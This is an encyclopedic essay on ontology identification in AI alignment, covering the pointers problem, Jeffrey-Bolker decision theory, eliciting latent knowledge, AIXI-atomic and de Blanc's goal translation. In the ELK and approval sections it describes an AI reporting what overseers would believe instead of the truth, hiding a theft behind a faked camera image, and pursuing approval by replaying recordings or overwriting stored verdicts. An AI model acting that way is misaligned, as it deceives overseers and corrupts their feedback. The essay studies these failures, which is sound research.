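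Eisenstat considers a simpler system, a random walk that two people divide into intervals at different points. Eisenstat expects that none of their variables will match one to one, but that a few of one person's variables will be enough to determine each of the other's with reasonable confidence. If trees and branches behave in the same way, an agent could model a forest very well without a single variable for what we call a tree, and someone writing a goal about trees would have to specify the right combination of several variables.

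## The view that goals should be stated in human concepts

People wanted healthy children and good harvests for thousands of years before anyone had a workable theory of matter, so their goals were not functions that take quantum fields as input. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that a goal should be stated in the terms people think in, rather than starting from physics.

### The pointers problem

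In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth accepts that what people value is, in principle, a function of the world's complete physical state. But nobody can process such a state, and people don't care about molecules for their own sake. They care about trees, cars and one another, which are latent variables in their models of the world. When someone sees a tree, for example, the eye receives only light and the brain infers the tree. Wentworth therefore treats a person's values as a function of the latent variables in that person's model.

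People also care what those variables actually are, whatever they come to believe about them. You may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if you will never find out. An AI that tries to learn your values can easily miss this. In Wentworth's example, the AI shows you pictures from several possible worlds and asks you to rank them. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so you rank it as highly as a peaceful one. You rank worlds low if their pictures include news photographs of mass graves. The AI may conclude that you object to genocides only when they are in the news.

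Ranking the AI's possible actions instead of pictures would require you to predict what each action leads to. Your model may be too inaccurate for that, or unable to represent the action. Someone who lived before modern biology could not have ranked a plan that involved genetic engineering. The AI also cannot simply infer your values from your choices, because you may care about the happiness of people your actions will never affect, and none of your choices would reveal that.

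The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks the problem probably has a good answer for "tree", because trees are a repeating pattern and even an alien could notice that examining one gives information about the others. His later work on natural latents develops this idea. "Perpetual motion machine" and "ghost" probably refer to nothing.

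Suppose someone wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, and there are no ghosts. If the person only lights some incense once a year, it seems right for the AI to ignore this wish and attend to their other ones. Ignoring it is less convincing if the person's reasons for being honest and for not harming relatives all depend on what the ancestors would feel. Such a person would presumably form new values after learning the truth, but might not trust their own first reaction, so the AI would need a way to tell a good revision from a bad one. Past behaviour is little help, because people also light incense to fit in or because they like it.

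Tegmark's example of the AI that works for human souls has the same structure, and he took it as a reason to write goals in physical quantities. But physical terms would not give this person what they want either, because no arrangement of particles is a happy ghost, and the wish could not even be stated in those terms.

### Choosing between two models

An AI built to help someone can use that person's model of the world, which may predict badly, or its own model, which predicts better but may lack the variables that the person's values depend on. Wentworth describes this as a dilemma. The AI's designers can improve its model, but they can't choose the human one.

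The dilemma also arises for things much more real than ghosts. Many people think of depression as a single hidden condition that causes poor sleep, fatigue and low mood. Suppose there is no such condition, only symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI that models each symptom and the links between them could treat patients better than one that uses the popular model. But it might have no variable for depression, so "cure depression" would not be defined in its terms. It must also avoid the tempting substitute of making people believe that depression has gone.

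One possible solution is to base the goal on people's standards for judging models instead of on their own models. Someone who knows little about depression can still have good reasons to trust an experienced psychiatrist's judgement over their own. Similarly, the goal could refer to whichever estimate of depression people would consider the most accurate. The AI could then use its better model, and its goal would still be about depression. However, it would also have to work out which estimate people would consider the most accurate, and a persuasive AI could influence whom they trust.

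### Utilities without physical worlds

In the reductive picture, utilities belong first to complete physical worlds. Demski replies in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that they don't have to. He turns to a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), using mathematics by Ethan Bolker.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory separates acts, states of the world and consequences. As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains, it requires the agent to rank every possible way of assigning consequences to states, including one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's theory uses only propositions, which can be about quarks, tables or the agent's own future choices. The agent can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Each proposition the agent considers possible has a probability P greater than zero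 and a utility U, which measures how much the agent would welcome learning that the proposition is true.

The main constraint is the averaging rule. If X and Y cannot both be true, then

U(X or Y) = [P(X) × U(X) + P(Y) × U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

So someone who would rather visit one museum than another must rank "one or the other" somewhere in between.

Suppose a box holds a single stone, and an agent that likes diamonds has these probabilities and utilities:

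| Proposition | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| The stone is a natural diamond | 0.3 | 10 |
| The stone is a laboratory-grown diamond | 0.1 | 6 |
| The stone is glass | 0.6 | −6 |
| The stone is a diamond of either sort | 0.4 | 9 |
| The stone is one of the three | 1 | 0 |

The 9 in the fourth row is (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.4. In the reductive picture, such calculations start from the utilities of complete worlds, but here the agent can start from any row. If it has never heard of laboratory-grown diamonds, it can give "diamond" a utility of 9. If it later learns about them, it must choose utilities for the two sorts that average to 9 when weighted by their probabilities.

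The agent can then divide each sort further, by size or by the positions of the atoms. Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms assume that any proposition, however detailed, can be divided into more specific ones. No proposition therefore describes the world completely, and there is no bottom layer whose utilities the agent must know first. Statements about atoms and statements about jewellery obey the same rule, and neither has priority. Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a version of the averaging rule and some more technical conditions, there are probabilities and utilities that represent them.

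This also changes Demski's example of the button that the agent can press on any day. The agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it revises as the days go by, rather than the utility of an endless history. A reviewer of the post responds with a case in which that probability can't be computed either. Someone picks a computer program at random, and the press happens on day n if the program halts after n steps. Any given day is easy to simulate, but the chance that a press ever happens is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute.

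The reviewer agrees with Demski that utilities over physical states cause problems when physics changes, but thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would specify the language of the propositions and how their utilities change with observation, and include a proof of something useful about the result. The reviewer adds that infra-Bayesian physicalism deals with the problem without giving up utility functions, though it has other drawbacks.

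The box shows that the averaging rule permits very different utilities. Natural and laboratory-grown diamonds must average to 9, which utilities of 10 and 6 satisfy, but so do 12 and 0, or 8 and 12. An agent that chose 12 and 0 would in effect have decided that laboratory-grown stones don't count. All three agents are coherent, and the framework provides no way to tell which one understood what its designers meant by "diamond".

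Preferences don't determine a single set of probabilities either. Multiply each probability in the table by 1 + U/20, and divide each utility by the same amount:

| Proposition | New probability | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| Natural diamond | 0.45 | 6.67 |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | 0.13 | 4.62 |
| Glass | 0.42 | −8.57 |
| Diamond of either sort | 0.58 | 6.21 |
| One of the three | 1 | 0 |

The new numbers preserve the ranking of the five propositions and obey the averaging rule. Someone who knew only this ranking could not tell whether the agent considered a diamond more likely than glass. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* prompted a question about this, and the answer was that extra conditions restore uniqueness, such as unbounded utilities or direct comparisons of probability. Without such conditions, an AI inferring a person's beliefs and values from their preferences would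 have more than one answer to choose from.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* describes another objection. Isaac Levi argued that it makes no sense for agents to assign probabilities to their own acts, while James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz replied that such probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often requires them. Demski prefers a looser version, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit with bets. He concedes that such an agent could put off a worthwhile task forever while always expecting to do it later.

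Jeffrey's framework shows that a goal can be mathematically rigorous without mentioning physics. But the agent assigns a utility of 9 to a proposition in its own model, and the framework doesn't explain what makes that proposition about diamonds.

### Getting an AI to report what it knows

If a trained AI's model already represents diamonds, its designers only need to find the part that does. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of machinery that guards a diamond. One part of its AI, the predictor, uses video from a camera and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then carries out whichever plan has predicted video that looks good to people.

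Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while a fake image covers the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have worked out that this will happen. Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an additional component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only in simple cases, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those right:

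- **The direct translator** works out the answer from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
- **The human simulator** works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

They disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when the answer matters most.

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator and looked for a counterexample to each. One idea is to penalize complexity, since the simulator must contain an entire human model of the world, while the translator needs only a mapping between two models. But the mapping gets longer as the two models become less alike. If the predictor models the world in low-level physics, then to count the people in a room the translator must map fields to atoms, atoms to molecules and molecules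 to bodies. The human model stays the same size, so at some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

Another proposal favours reporters that can answer early in the predictor's computation, because a theft happens before any evidence of it appears on camera. The counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is not yet settled. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either fact is settled will finish sooner than an honest one.

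According to the complexity argument, a very detailed physical model would make an AI harder to direct, because the extra detail makes human concepts harder to extract. Christiano and colleagues doubt, though, that real systems will model the world in terms of atoms. They worry more about messy differences between ontologies that can't be described as higher or lower level. They were unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty, and they hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022.

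As of 2026, nobody has a general solution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on training that relies only on feedback on an AI's behaviour. Suppose the feedback is always correct during training, but the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside it. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an AI can learn to predict them, every fully capable agent will report what the evaluator would believe.

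The first result shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and neither result rules out methods that look inside the AI. But both results assume that the AI and its developers use the same variables, so the difficulty would remain even if the two shared an ontology. If they don't, it is unclear what honesty would require. Friedl and colleagues ask what it would mean for an AI to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its model.

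Methods that look inside a language model have had some success. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even though its output was wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested such techniques, and some based on prompting, under harder conditions. They gave Llama 3.1 models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a remark that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most techniques lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. In another test, which asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every technique sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

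The models were fairly small, and Canavan and colleagues didn't try every technique. Still, their results illustrate a problem with pointing to a concept inside an AI. The concept may well be there, but a search can find a more prominent one first. The researchers could see the failure in the mathematics test because they knew the right answers, but someone searching for a concept like suffering in an unfamiliar creature would have no answers to check against.

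*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the model can act on what it has learned about an ideal evaluator when deployed. This depends on the model extrapolating towards the truth, not just towards what a very careful person would believe.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now works mainly on explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by an ARC researcher, reports that ARC can estimate the average output of certain simple networks from their weights more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. The researcher says a plan to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons is "mostly on the back burner" because nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture. The researcher considers deciding what an AI should be aligned to the most neglected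 part of the agenda. That would require a mathematically defined function that scores an AI's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, which is close to the utility function that the human-concepts view was meant to avoid. Christiano has returned to run ARC, and in *Returning to ARC* he commits to spending his next six months mainly on this agenda.

### An AI that models everything as quantum fields

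AI researchers have debated an extreme version of the translation problem, in which an AI models the whole world as quantum fields and has no built-in concept of a person. No real computer could run such a model. The AI's designers train it to match the judgements of a human overseer, such as a philosopher who approves or disapproves of its plans. The fields determine what the philosopher will say, so the AI learns to predict every verdict. The designers then put it to work without the philosopher, but its goal is still to win approval.

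During training, "approval" could have referred to several things that always went together:

| What "approval" might refer to | With the philosopher present | Once the philosopher has gone |
|---|---|---|
| What the philosopher would say about the plan | Matches every verdict | Still about the philosopher, but nobody gives a verdict |
| A pattern of sound waves in one part of the room | Matches every verdict | Whatever sounds occur there |
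| The contents of the computer memory that stores the verdicts | Matches every verdict | Whatever anyone writes there |

Perfect predictions during training don't show which of these the AI has learned. If it has learned the second or third, it can achieve its goal by playing a recording or overwriting the memory.

Those who think the danger is exaggerated argue that an AI trained on text must constantly translate between fields and words to predict the next word of a book. It would therefore become very good at this, and should be able to answer questions such as whether people would call something a company. They conclude that we could give it goals in our own terms. The other side replies that the AI would interpret those goals in its own terms. It could perhaps consult our concepts, but it would have no reason to, since it could always predict better using the fields.

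The two sides also disagree about whether testing would reveal that a model has learned the wrong thing. Engineers routinely test a model on data they kept out of its training, but those data usually come from the same source and include the philosopher's actual verdicts. The situations that matter are those in which there will never be a verdict to compare with. A person could be kept present at all times, but it is hard to see how people could review everything a widely used AI does.

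Another reply is that the trouble comes from the AI knowing too much about how its training data came about, not from its alien concepts. An AI with ordinary human concepts could also learn to care about the stored record instead of the philosopher, and an AI that thought in terms of fields might happen to learn the right thing. The AI's mistakes on new data would also be fairly obvious, and its makers would have a commercial reason to fix them.

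The SmartVault supports the first part of this reply, because the human simulator can arise in an AI with ordinary concepts. It also casts doubt on the second part, since the human simulator's mistakes are the ones people can't see. Alien concepts do seem to make the problem worse. "What the philosopher thinks" is about as simple as "what the computer recorded" in human terms. But in terms of fields, a philosopher's opinion would take an enormous definition, while a region of air is easy to specify by its coordinates. An AI that preferred simple hypotheses would then tend to settle on the region of air instead of the philosopher's opinion.

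Even the first row of the table is only what the philosopher would say, which is the human simulator's answer. If a fake image covered the camera, the philosopher would approve even though the diamond was gone.

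## What happens to the goal when the physics is revised

Diamond is easier to define in terms of atoms than almost anything else people value. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent that makes as much of it as possible. Because the goal is diamond and the agent has unlimited computing power, neither the complexity of human values nor slow hardware can explain a failure. The goal can still fail because the person who writes it may not know what carbon atoms are made of.

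On Yudkowsky's definition, a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The value of a history of the universe is

U = Σ (time that a carbon atom spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms)

where the sum runs over all carbon atoms, and the time is what a clock travelling with the atom would show. An earlier version of the page said "three" instead of "four", and a reader pointed out the mistake. Atoms in graphite have three carbon neighbours, so that version would have filled the universe with pencil lead. The corrected definition has an oddity too, since it counts the central atom of neopentane, a flammable gas. But only one in five of neopentane's carbon atoms qualifies, so an agent after a high score would still make diamond.

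### An agent that can only imagine atoms

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about mathematics and AI alignment, describes hypothetical programmers who know the physics of about 1900, including atoms but not nuclei. They start from AIXI, which considers every program that could predict its inputs, but they don't know how to find diamonds inside an arbitrary program. So they build a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all complete universes of classical atoms.

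Each atom in these universes is a record with a type number, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the records of type 6 whose lists contain exactly four other records of type 6. The programmers also supply a rule that converts any simulated universe into the picture it would produce on the agent's webcam. The agent compares these pictures with what it sees, adjusts the probability of each universe, and takes the action that leads to the most diamond on average. Classical physics gets some things wrong, such as the glow of a hot oven, so Arbital supposes that the programmers have added special rules to cover everything they have observed.

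Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. None of the universes in its hypotheses contains a nucleus, so it needs an arrangement of classical atoms that would produce the same pictures. One option is to add another special rule for each surprising result, but that hypothesis grows with every experiment. Another is to suppose that the atoms form a computer that simulates quantum physics. This hypothesis stays about the same length however many experiments the agent sees.

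Suppose each special rule takes 100 bits to describe, and the computer and its program take a million. After 20,000 experiments, the special rules take two million bits. If the agent halves a hypothesis's initial probability for every extra bit, as AIXI does, it will be practically certain that the computer exists. It now believes it lives in a universe of classical atoms, where an enormous machine simulates a quantum world and sends the results to the agent's webcam.

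On this hypothesis, the diamonds the agent sees on its webcam are patterns in the machine's memory and contain no records of type 6. Any diamond that counts must be outside the simulation, so the agent chooses actions for their effects there. Arbital says it isn't obvious what such an agent would do. There is no particular reason to expect it to make diamonds in our world.

AIXI-atomic loses track of every real diamond even though its utility function remains well defined throughout, since each universe it considers contains a definite number of diamonds. Tegmark claimed being well defined as an advantage of physical goals.

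Letting the agent believe in quantum physics would not be enough to fix this. Suppose its hypotheses include quantum universes, but the utility function finds no records of type 6 there and returns 0. Then

expected utility = P(atomic universe) × (expected diamond in atomic universes) + P(quantum universe) × 0

Only the first term depends on what the agent does, so an agent that thinks the chance of an atomic universe is one in a billion will make the same choices as an agent that is certain the universe is atomic. Arbital describes both agents as caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

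Today's programmers could avoid this particular mistake by writing the goal in terms of quantum fields. But physicists have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and may yet discover something more fundamental.

### Not knowing the world and not knowing the model

AIXI-atomic fails because of what Arbital calls an unknown substrate. Its programmers know exactly where carbon is in the agent's model, but they are wrong about what carbon actually is. Arbital distinguishes this from an unknown representation, where the programmers know what diamonds are but can't find them in the model.

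A practical agent would often change its representation without learning any new physics. It might model an aircraft as a set of wing shapes when working on aerodynamics, model it as atoms when studying corrosion, and use neither model when booking a flight. If it switched to a more efficient way of storing facts about crystals, a utility function that searched for records in the old format would stop working. The Arbital article therefore predicts this kind of problem long before an AI makes discoveries in physics. When the article appeared, nobody had proposed a formal theory of how to reason about probabilities with such a multi-level map, even one that assumed infinite computing power.

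### Translating a goal from one model to another

AIXI-atomic never abandons its old ontology. De Blanc considers agents that do abandon theirs, and proposes a way to translate their goals. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step in these models, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state.

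The translation is a table φ. For every state j of the new model, φ(i, j) is the probability that j corresponds to state i of the old one. The new utilities are then weighted averages of the old ones:

U_new(j) = Σᵢ φ(i, j) × U_old(i)

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second table for translating back and chooses both tables so that each model can imitate the other as well as possible. To imitate the new model, one translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict what an action will do, and translates the result back. This should match the new model's own prediction for every action, and both models should also give the same predictions about what the agent will observe. The mismatch is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A computer searches for the tables that minimize this sum, without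 using the agent's goal.

De Blanc's example is a corridor that the agent believes to be four cells long. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four cells are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. After ten searches from random starting points, the best table was:

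| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Since only old cell 4 had any value, the new utilities are the bottom row, and the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer. The same table translates other goals less neatly:

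| Old goal | Old utilities | New utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Go as far right as possible | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1.495, 2, 3 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0 |

In the last row, the agent would go to new cell 4. That suits someone who meant "one step from the right end", but someone who meant "two steps from the left end" would want new cell 3, which scores only half as much. In a corridor of four cells, both descriptions referred to the same cell, so the old utilities don't show which one the author meant.

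The ends translate cleanly because the agent can see them, whereas the middle cells all look alike. An agent that moves right from new cell 3 always arrives in new cell 4. If the same prediction is made through the old model, using the published tables, new cell 4 gets a probability of only 36% and the right end gets almost 50%. De Blanc observes that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information, which is true for the ends, but new cell 3 comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

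De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies. If two models each have thirty yes/no variables, each model has about a billion states, so φ would need about 10^18 entries, one for each pair of states. The method also requires the agent to keep the same sensors and motors. De Blanc leaves continuous models and time steps of different sizes to others.

A more basic limitation follows from de Blanc's requirement that only the structure of the models should matter, not the labels on their states. Suppose that both models have one state in which an original painting hangs on a wall and another in which a perfect forgery does, and that the agent can either leave the canvas alone or swap it for the other one. Matching original with original gives a perfect fit, but so does matching original with forgery, because the two states behave identically. If the search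 finds the second match, an agent that wanted to keep the original will replace it with the forgery. Diamonds are safer because they scratch glass and sparkle, and these differences in behavior can help the search match them correctly.

De Blanc's search always returns some translation, even when no good one exists. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which a concept in one model must be a function of the variables in another.

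### Rescuing the utility function

People usually handle such changes without a search. When they learned that water is H₂O, they went on wanting water. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* turns this habit into the rule that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default value Y as we valued X.

Arbital describes people who value warmth for its own sake and want the world to be warm, not merely to feel that it is. Scientists then prove that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some people despair, concluding that the universe contains no warmth, only particles that individually have no temperature. According to Arbital, their despair relies on the value judgement that warmth matters only if it is basic to physics, which no experiment has shown. Warmth can be real even though it consists of particle motion, just as a sock is real even though it consists of woven threads.

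The rule is a recommendation, and consistency alone doesn't require anyone to follow it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is consistent, and so is one that values the motion of particles. Neither has any reason to become the other. Arbital argues that it wouldn't be sensible to end up assigning zero to everything. That is a good argument to offer a person who hasn't decided yet, but AIXI-atomic isn't undecided and would never consider it. Its designers would have to build the rule in, and Arbital says there is no candidate formula for doing so. That seems too strong given de Blanc's earlier proposal, although that method covers only small models.

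Even for people, the rule gives a clear answer only if there is a single Y. Heat is harder than Arbital's example suggests, because it has more than one candidate for Y. Someone who transfers the value of warmth to molecular motion will not value the radiation inside a hot oven, but someone who transfers it to temperature as physicists now define it will. Arbital also describes a more extreme case, in which people had always treated the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper as the same good thing. When they learn that the two are unrelated, they might value both separately or lose interest in one.

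Sometimes the old theory was false. Scientists once thought heat was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. Caloric doesn't exist, and looking for the most similar thing that does might lead to electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the feelings about warmth that the person had before adopting the theory, and attaching those to the motion of particles. It treats the belief that goodness is whatever God commands the same way. A believer who loses their faith could despair, obey the nearest thing to a God, or return to the moral feelings they had before they attributed them to God's commands.

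The same approach might help with the wish, in Wentworth's account of the pointers problem, that the ghosts of one's ancestors be happy. That wish may come from an affection for the ancestors that doesn't depend on ghosts existing. Tegmark's AI, which works to get human souls into heaven, has only the goal its programmers wrote and no such feelings to return to.

Going back can also discard too much. Arbital notes that the Christian belief that God created all souls equal helped produce opposition to slavery. Someone who doesn't share that belief would still want to keep some of the convictions that grew out of it. Arbital lists several rules for deciding which convictions to keep but doesn't choose between them.

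Philosophers of science have debated for decades whether the terms of a discarded theory can be translated into those of its successor. They call the failure of translation incommensurability. Pärnpuu (2016) treats incommensurability, along with reduction and multiple realizability, as part of the problem of specifying an AI's goal in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

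Suppose an agent built in 1900 accepts the new physics and transfers its goal from carbon atoms to nuclei with six protons. It discovers that some of these nuclei have six neutrons, some seven and some eight. Carbon-14, the kind with eight, forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but is heavier. The programmers never specified whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, because they didn't know about neutrons.

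Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so it includes carbon-14. Arbital also suggests finding carbon in an unfamiliar model by searching for things made of six particles of one sort, six of another and six of a third, each bonded to four similar things. Read literally, this pattern requires exactly six neutrons, so it conflicts with the definition, apparently by accident. About 1% of natural carbon atoms have seven neutrons. The pattern would exclude those atoms and their neighbours, or about 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond, so an agent with this goal would have to purify its carbon first.

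Once someone has made the choice, some of the consequences follow from physics. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,730 years. When a carbon-14 atom in a diamond decays, it stops counting, and so do its four neighbours, because each has lost a carbon neighbour. So an agent with Yudkowsky's goal would prefer stable carbon for a diamond meant to last, even though a carbon-14 atom counts just as much until it decays.

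Relativity creates a similar choice about time. An author who knew only Newton's physics would have written "time" without specifying which clock measures it. If a diamond travels at 87% of the speed of light, a clock beside it runs at half the speed of a clock on Earth. Yudkowsky's definition uses the clock beside the diamond, so the diamond scores half as much during the trip as it would have on Earth. If a goal were about years of happy life, an agent would have quite different reasons to send people on fast journeys or keep them at home, depending on which clock the goal used.

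Arbital argues that chimpanzees pose the same kind of question as carbon-14. Someone who knows only humans and rocks can treat "person" as a single indivisible category. Neuroscience then shows that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. They can plan and they show empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. Even if everyone agreed on these facts, they would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Any redefinition of "person" in terms of brain parts includes an answer to that question, whether or not its author notices.

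The choice hardly matters to anyone in the case of isotopes, but it obviously matters for chimpanzees, and learning more about brains won't settle it. This limits what we can expect from a general theory of how concepts change. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) represents an agent's experience and its concepts as strings of symbols that must fit together under a strict condition, and examines why concepts split, merge and change their boundaries when explanations improve. With such a theory, an agent might learn that its concept of carbon has split in two, but it would still need to know which half to value.

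Whether an AI could learn this from examples is disputed. *Implications of automated ontology identification* discusses whether a small set of examples could be enough to extend our concepts to unfamiliar cases. If extending a concept also depends on our values, a few hundred labelled pictures of diamonds would have to contain information about those values. A participant in the discussion replies that people learn one another's concepts from very few examples and can often tell when someone has understood. That is true, but those people already have similar values.

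Arbital suggests that an agent might handle the clear cases by a formal rule and ask its programmers about the rest. But the agent's goal must specify who the programmers are. If the goal describes them as things made of carbon atoms, and the agent's new model contains only quantum fields, the agent can't find anyone to ask.

### Whether hand-written definitions are to blame

Paul Christiano, commenting on Arbital's article, objected that this difficulty arises only if someone writes down a model of the world and specifies where the programmers or the diamonds are in it. A goal could instead be indirect and rely on the agent's perceptions. The agent would learn what "programmer" means as it learns any other word, and could relearn it the same way under the new physics. Christiano thought it more likely that the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its beliefs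 about physics, and would even help it revise its physics.

Christiano thought the problem was an artifact of the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write the definition by hand. Everyone agreed that writing the definition by hand was a dead end for real human values, and Christiano thought it was almost as obviously a dead end for diamond. He accepted that getting agents to care about things in the outside world was a real problem, but called this a very strange way to describe or attack it.

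Human experience gives the objection some support. Physics students don't lose interest in food or music when they learn quantum mechanics, although nobody has given them a formula for translating their goals. But a new picture of the world can also change people's goals a great deal, as sometimes happens when they stop believing in God.

The objection also assumes that the learning process found the right meaning the first time. An agent that learned "diamond" from labelled photographs might have learned to refer to something else, like the AI that learned to seek a philosopher's approval, and rerunning the process after a revolution in physics would not correct that. So Christiano's argument shows that new physics needn't create a special problem for an agent that learns its concepts, but the agent still has to learn the right ones.

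Christiano's later work focused on that difficulty. His report with Cotra and Xu on eliciting latent knowledge cites de Blanc and Arbital as predecessors, and the Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the report's core difficulty as closely related to ontology identification. The model is now one that an AI has learned, and nobody has written a definition of diamond in it.

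Christiano and colleagues regard new physics as a relatively mild case. If an AI replaced our physics with something like vibrating strings, they would expect the translation to be comparatively easy to find, because scientists who develop a new theory can keep track of how its parts produce the things in the old one. In a related thought experiment, aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code and a computer to run it on. Discovering those rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. But by watching the simulation run and comparing it with the people on the screen, we might find the right correspondence in a few years, and it might then seem obvious.

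A harder mismatch would arise if an AI predicted the long-term future from principles about societies and the spread of ideas that never mention what any individual believes or wants. Someone whose goal was about individuals would have to recover them from a model that doesn't explicitly represent them. The AI's concepts would be on a higher level than ours, so a more detailed description of particles would not help.

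One proposal would replace the definition of diamond with a few facts about it. The person writing the goal might not know which configurations of quarks are diamonds, but does know that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. A program could then search the AI's model for something that fits these facts. They remain true when physicists revise their account of quarks, so this approach is more durable than counting records of type 6. It is difficult, however, to state the facts so that the search must find diamonds themselves rather than what people would believe about them.

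*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This makes it harder to avoid the problem by training an agent without giving it an explicit model. The paper also shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices, as the probabilities that a given action leads from one state to another. But researchers have to specify the states beforehand, so the method doesn't show where an agent that divides up the world in its own way represents diamonds.

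A standard starting point is still to define goals over a fixed set of states. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes a utility-maximizing agent as having a world-model and a utility function that assigns a number to every trajectory, or possible course of events. The world-model includes the probability of each next state after an action. It may be wrong, as when a pizza delivery drone has a mislabelled map. The drone can correct its world-model and keep its utility function, because the corrected map still describes the same set of states. But an agent that switches from a physics of atoms to one of quantum fields replaces the states themselves, so its utility function assigns no number to the new trajectories until someone supplies a translation between the old states and the new ones.

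## Finding organisms and agents in a physical model

A complete physical model of a pond would list every particle without labeling which ones make up a frog. Someone who wants an agent to protect living things, or to satisfy the preferences of whatever has preferences, needs a formula that identifies those things from the list. The formula for counting gliders doesn't help here, because its author already knew what a glider looks like. Several researchers have proposed more general formulas that start from physical states and laws. We can judge each one by its false positives and false negatives.

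### Reading preferences off a structure

Oesterheld wants to define the satisfaction of everyone's preferences in a world made of cells. Economists' formulas for this start from a list of agents and their utility functions, but a grid of cells comes with no such list. Oesterheld therefore considers every structure, meaning any finite set of cells together with their values at some time step. For each structure s and each utility function u over histories, Bayes' theorem gives

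P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put s there. P(u) is how plausible the goal is in advance, and dividing by P(s) makes the results for all the goals add up to 1. The result, P(u | s), is the weight of goal u in the structure's preferences. Oesterheld thinks that a physical world contains only the structure, so there are no hidden "true intentions" for the formula to discover.

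Here is a small example. A square of four cells in an otherwise empty Game of Life grid has 16 possible structures. Suppose there are only two possible goals. "Life" gives a history 1 if the square contains live cells ten steps later and 0 if it doesn't, while "indifference" gives every history 0. Only five of the 16 structures lead to live cells: the block of four, and the four L shapes that turn into a block. A chooser who wants life picks one of these five at random, so P(block | life) is 1/5. An indifferent chooser picks any of the 16, so P(block | indifference) is 1/16. The weight of "life" in the block's preferences then depends on the prior:

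| Prior probability of "life" | Weight of "life", given a block |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 76% |
| 1/10 | 26% |
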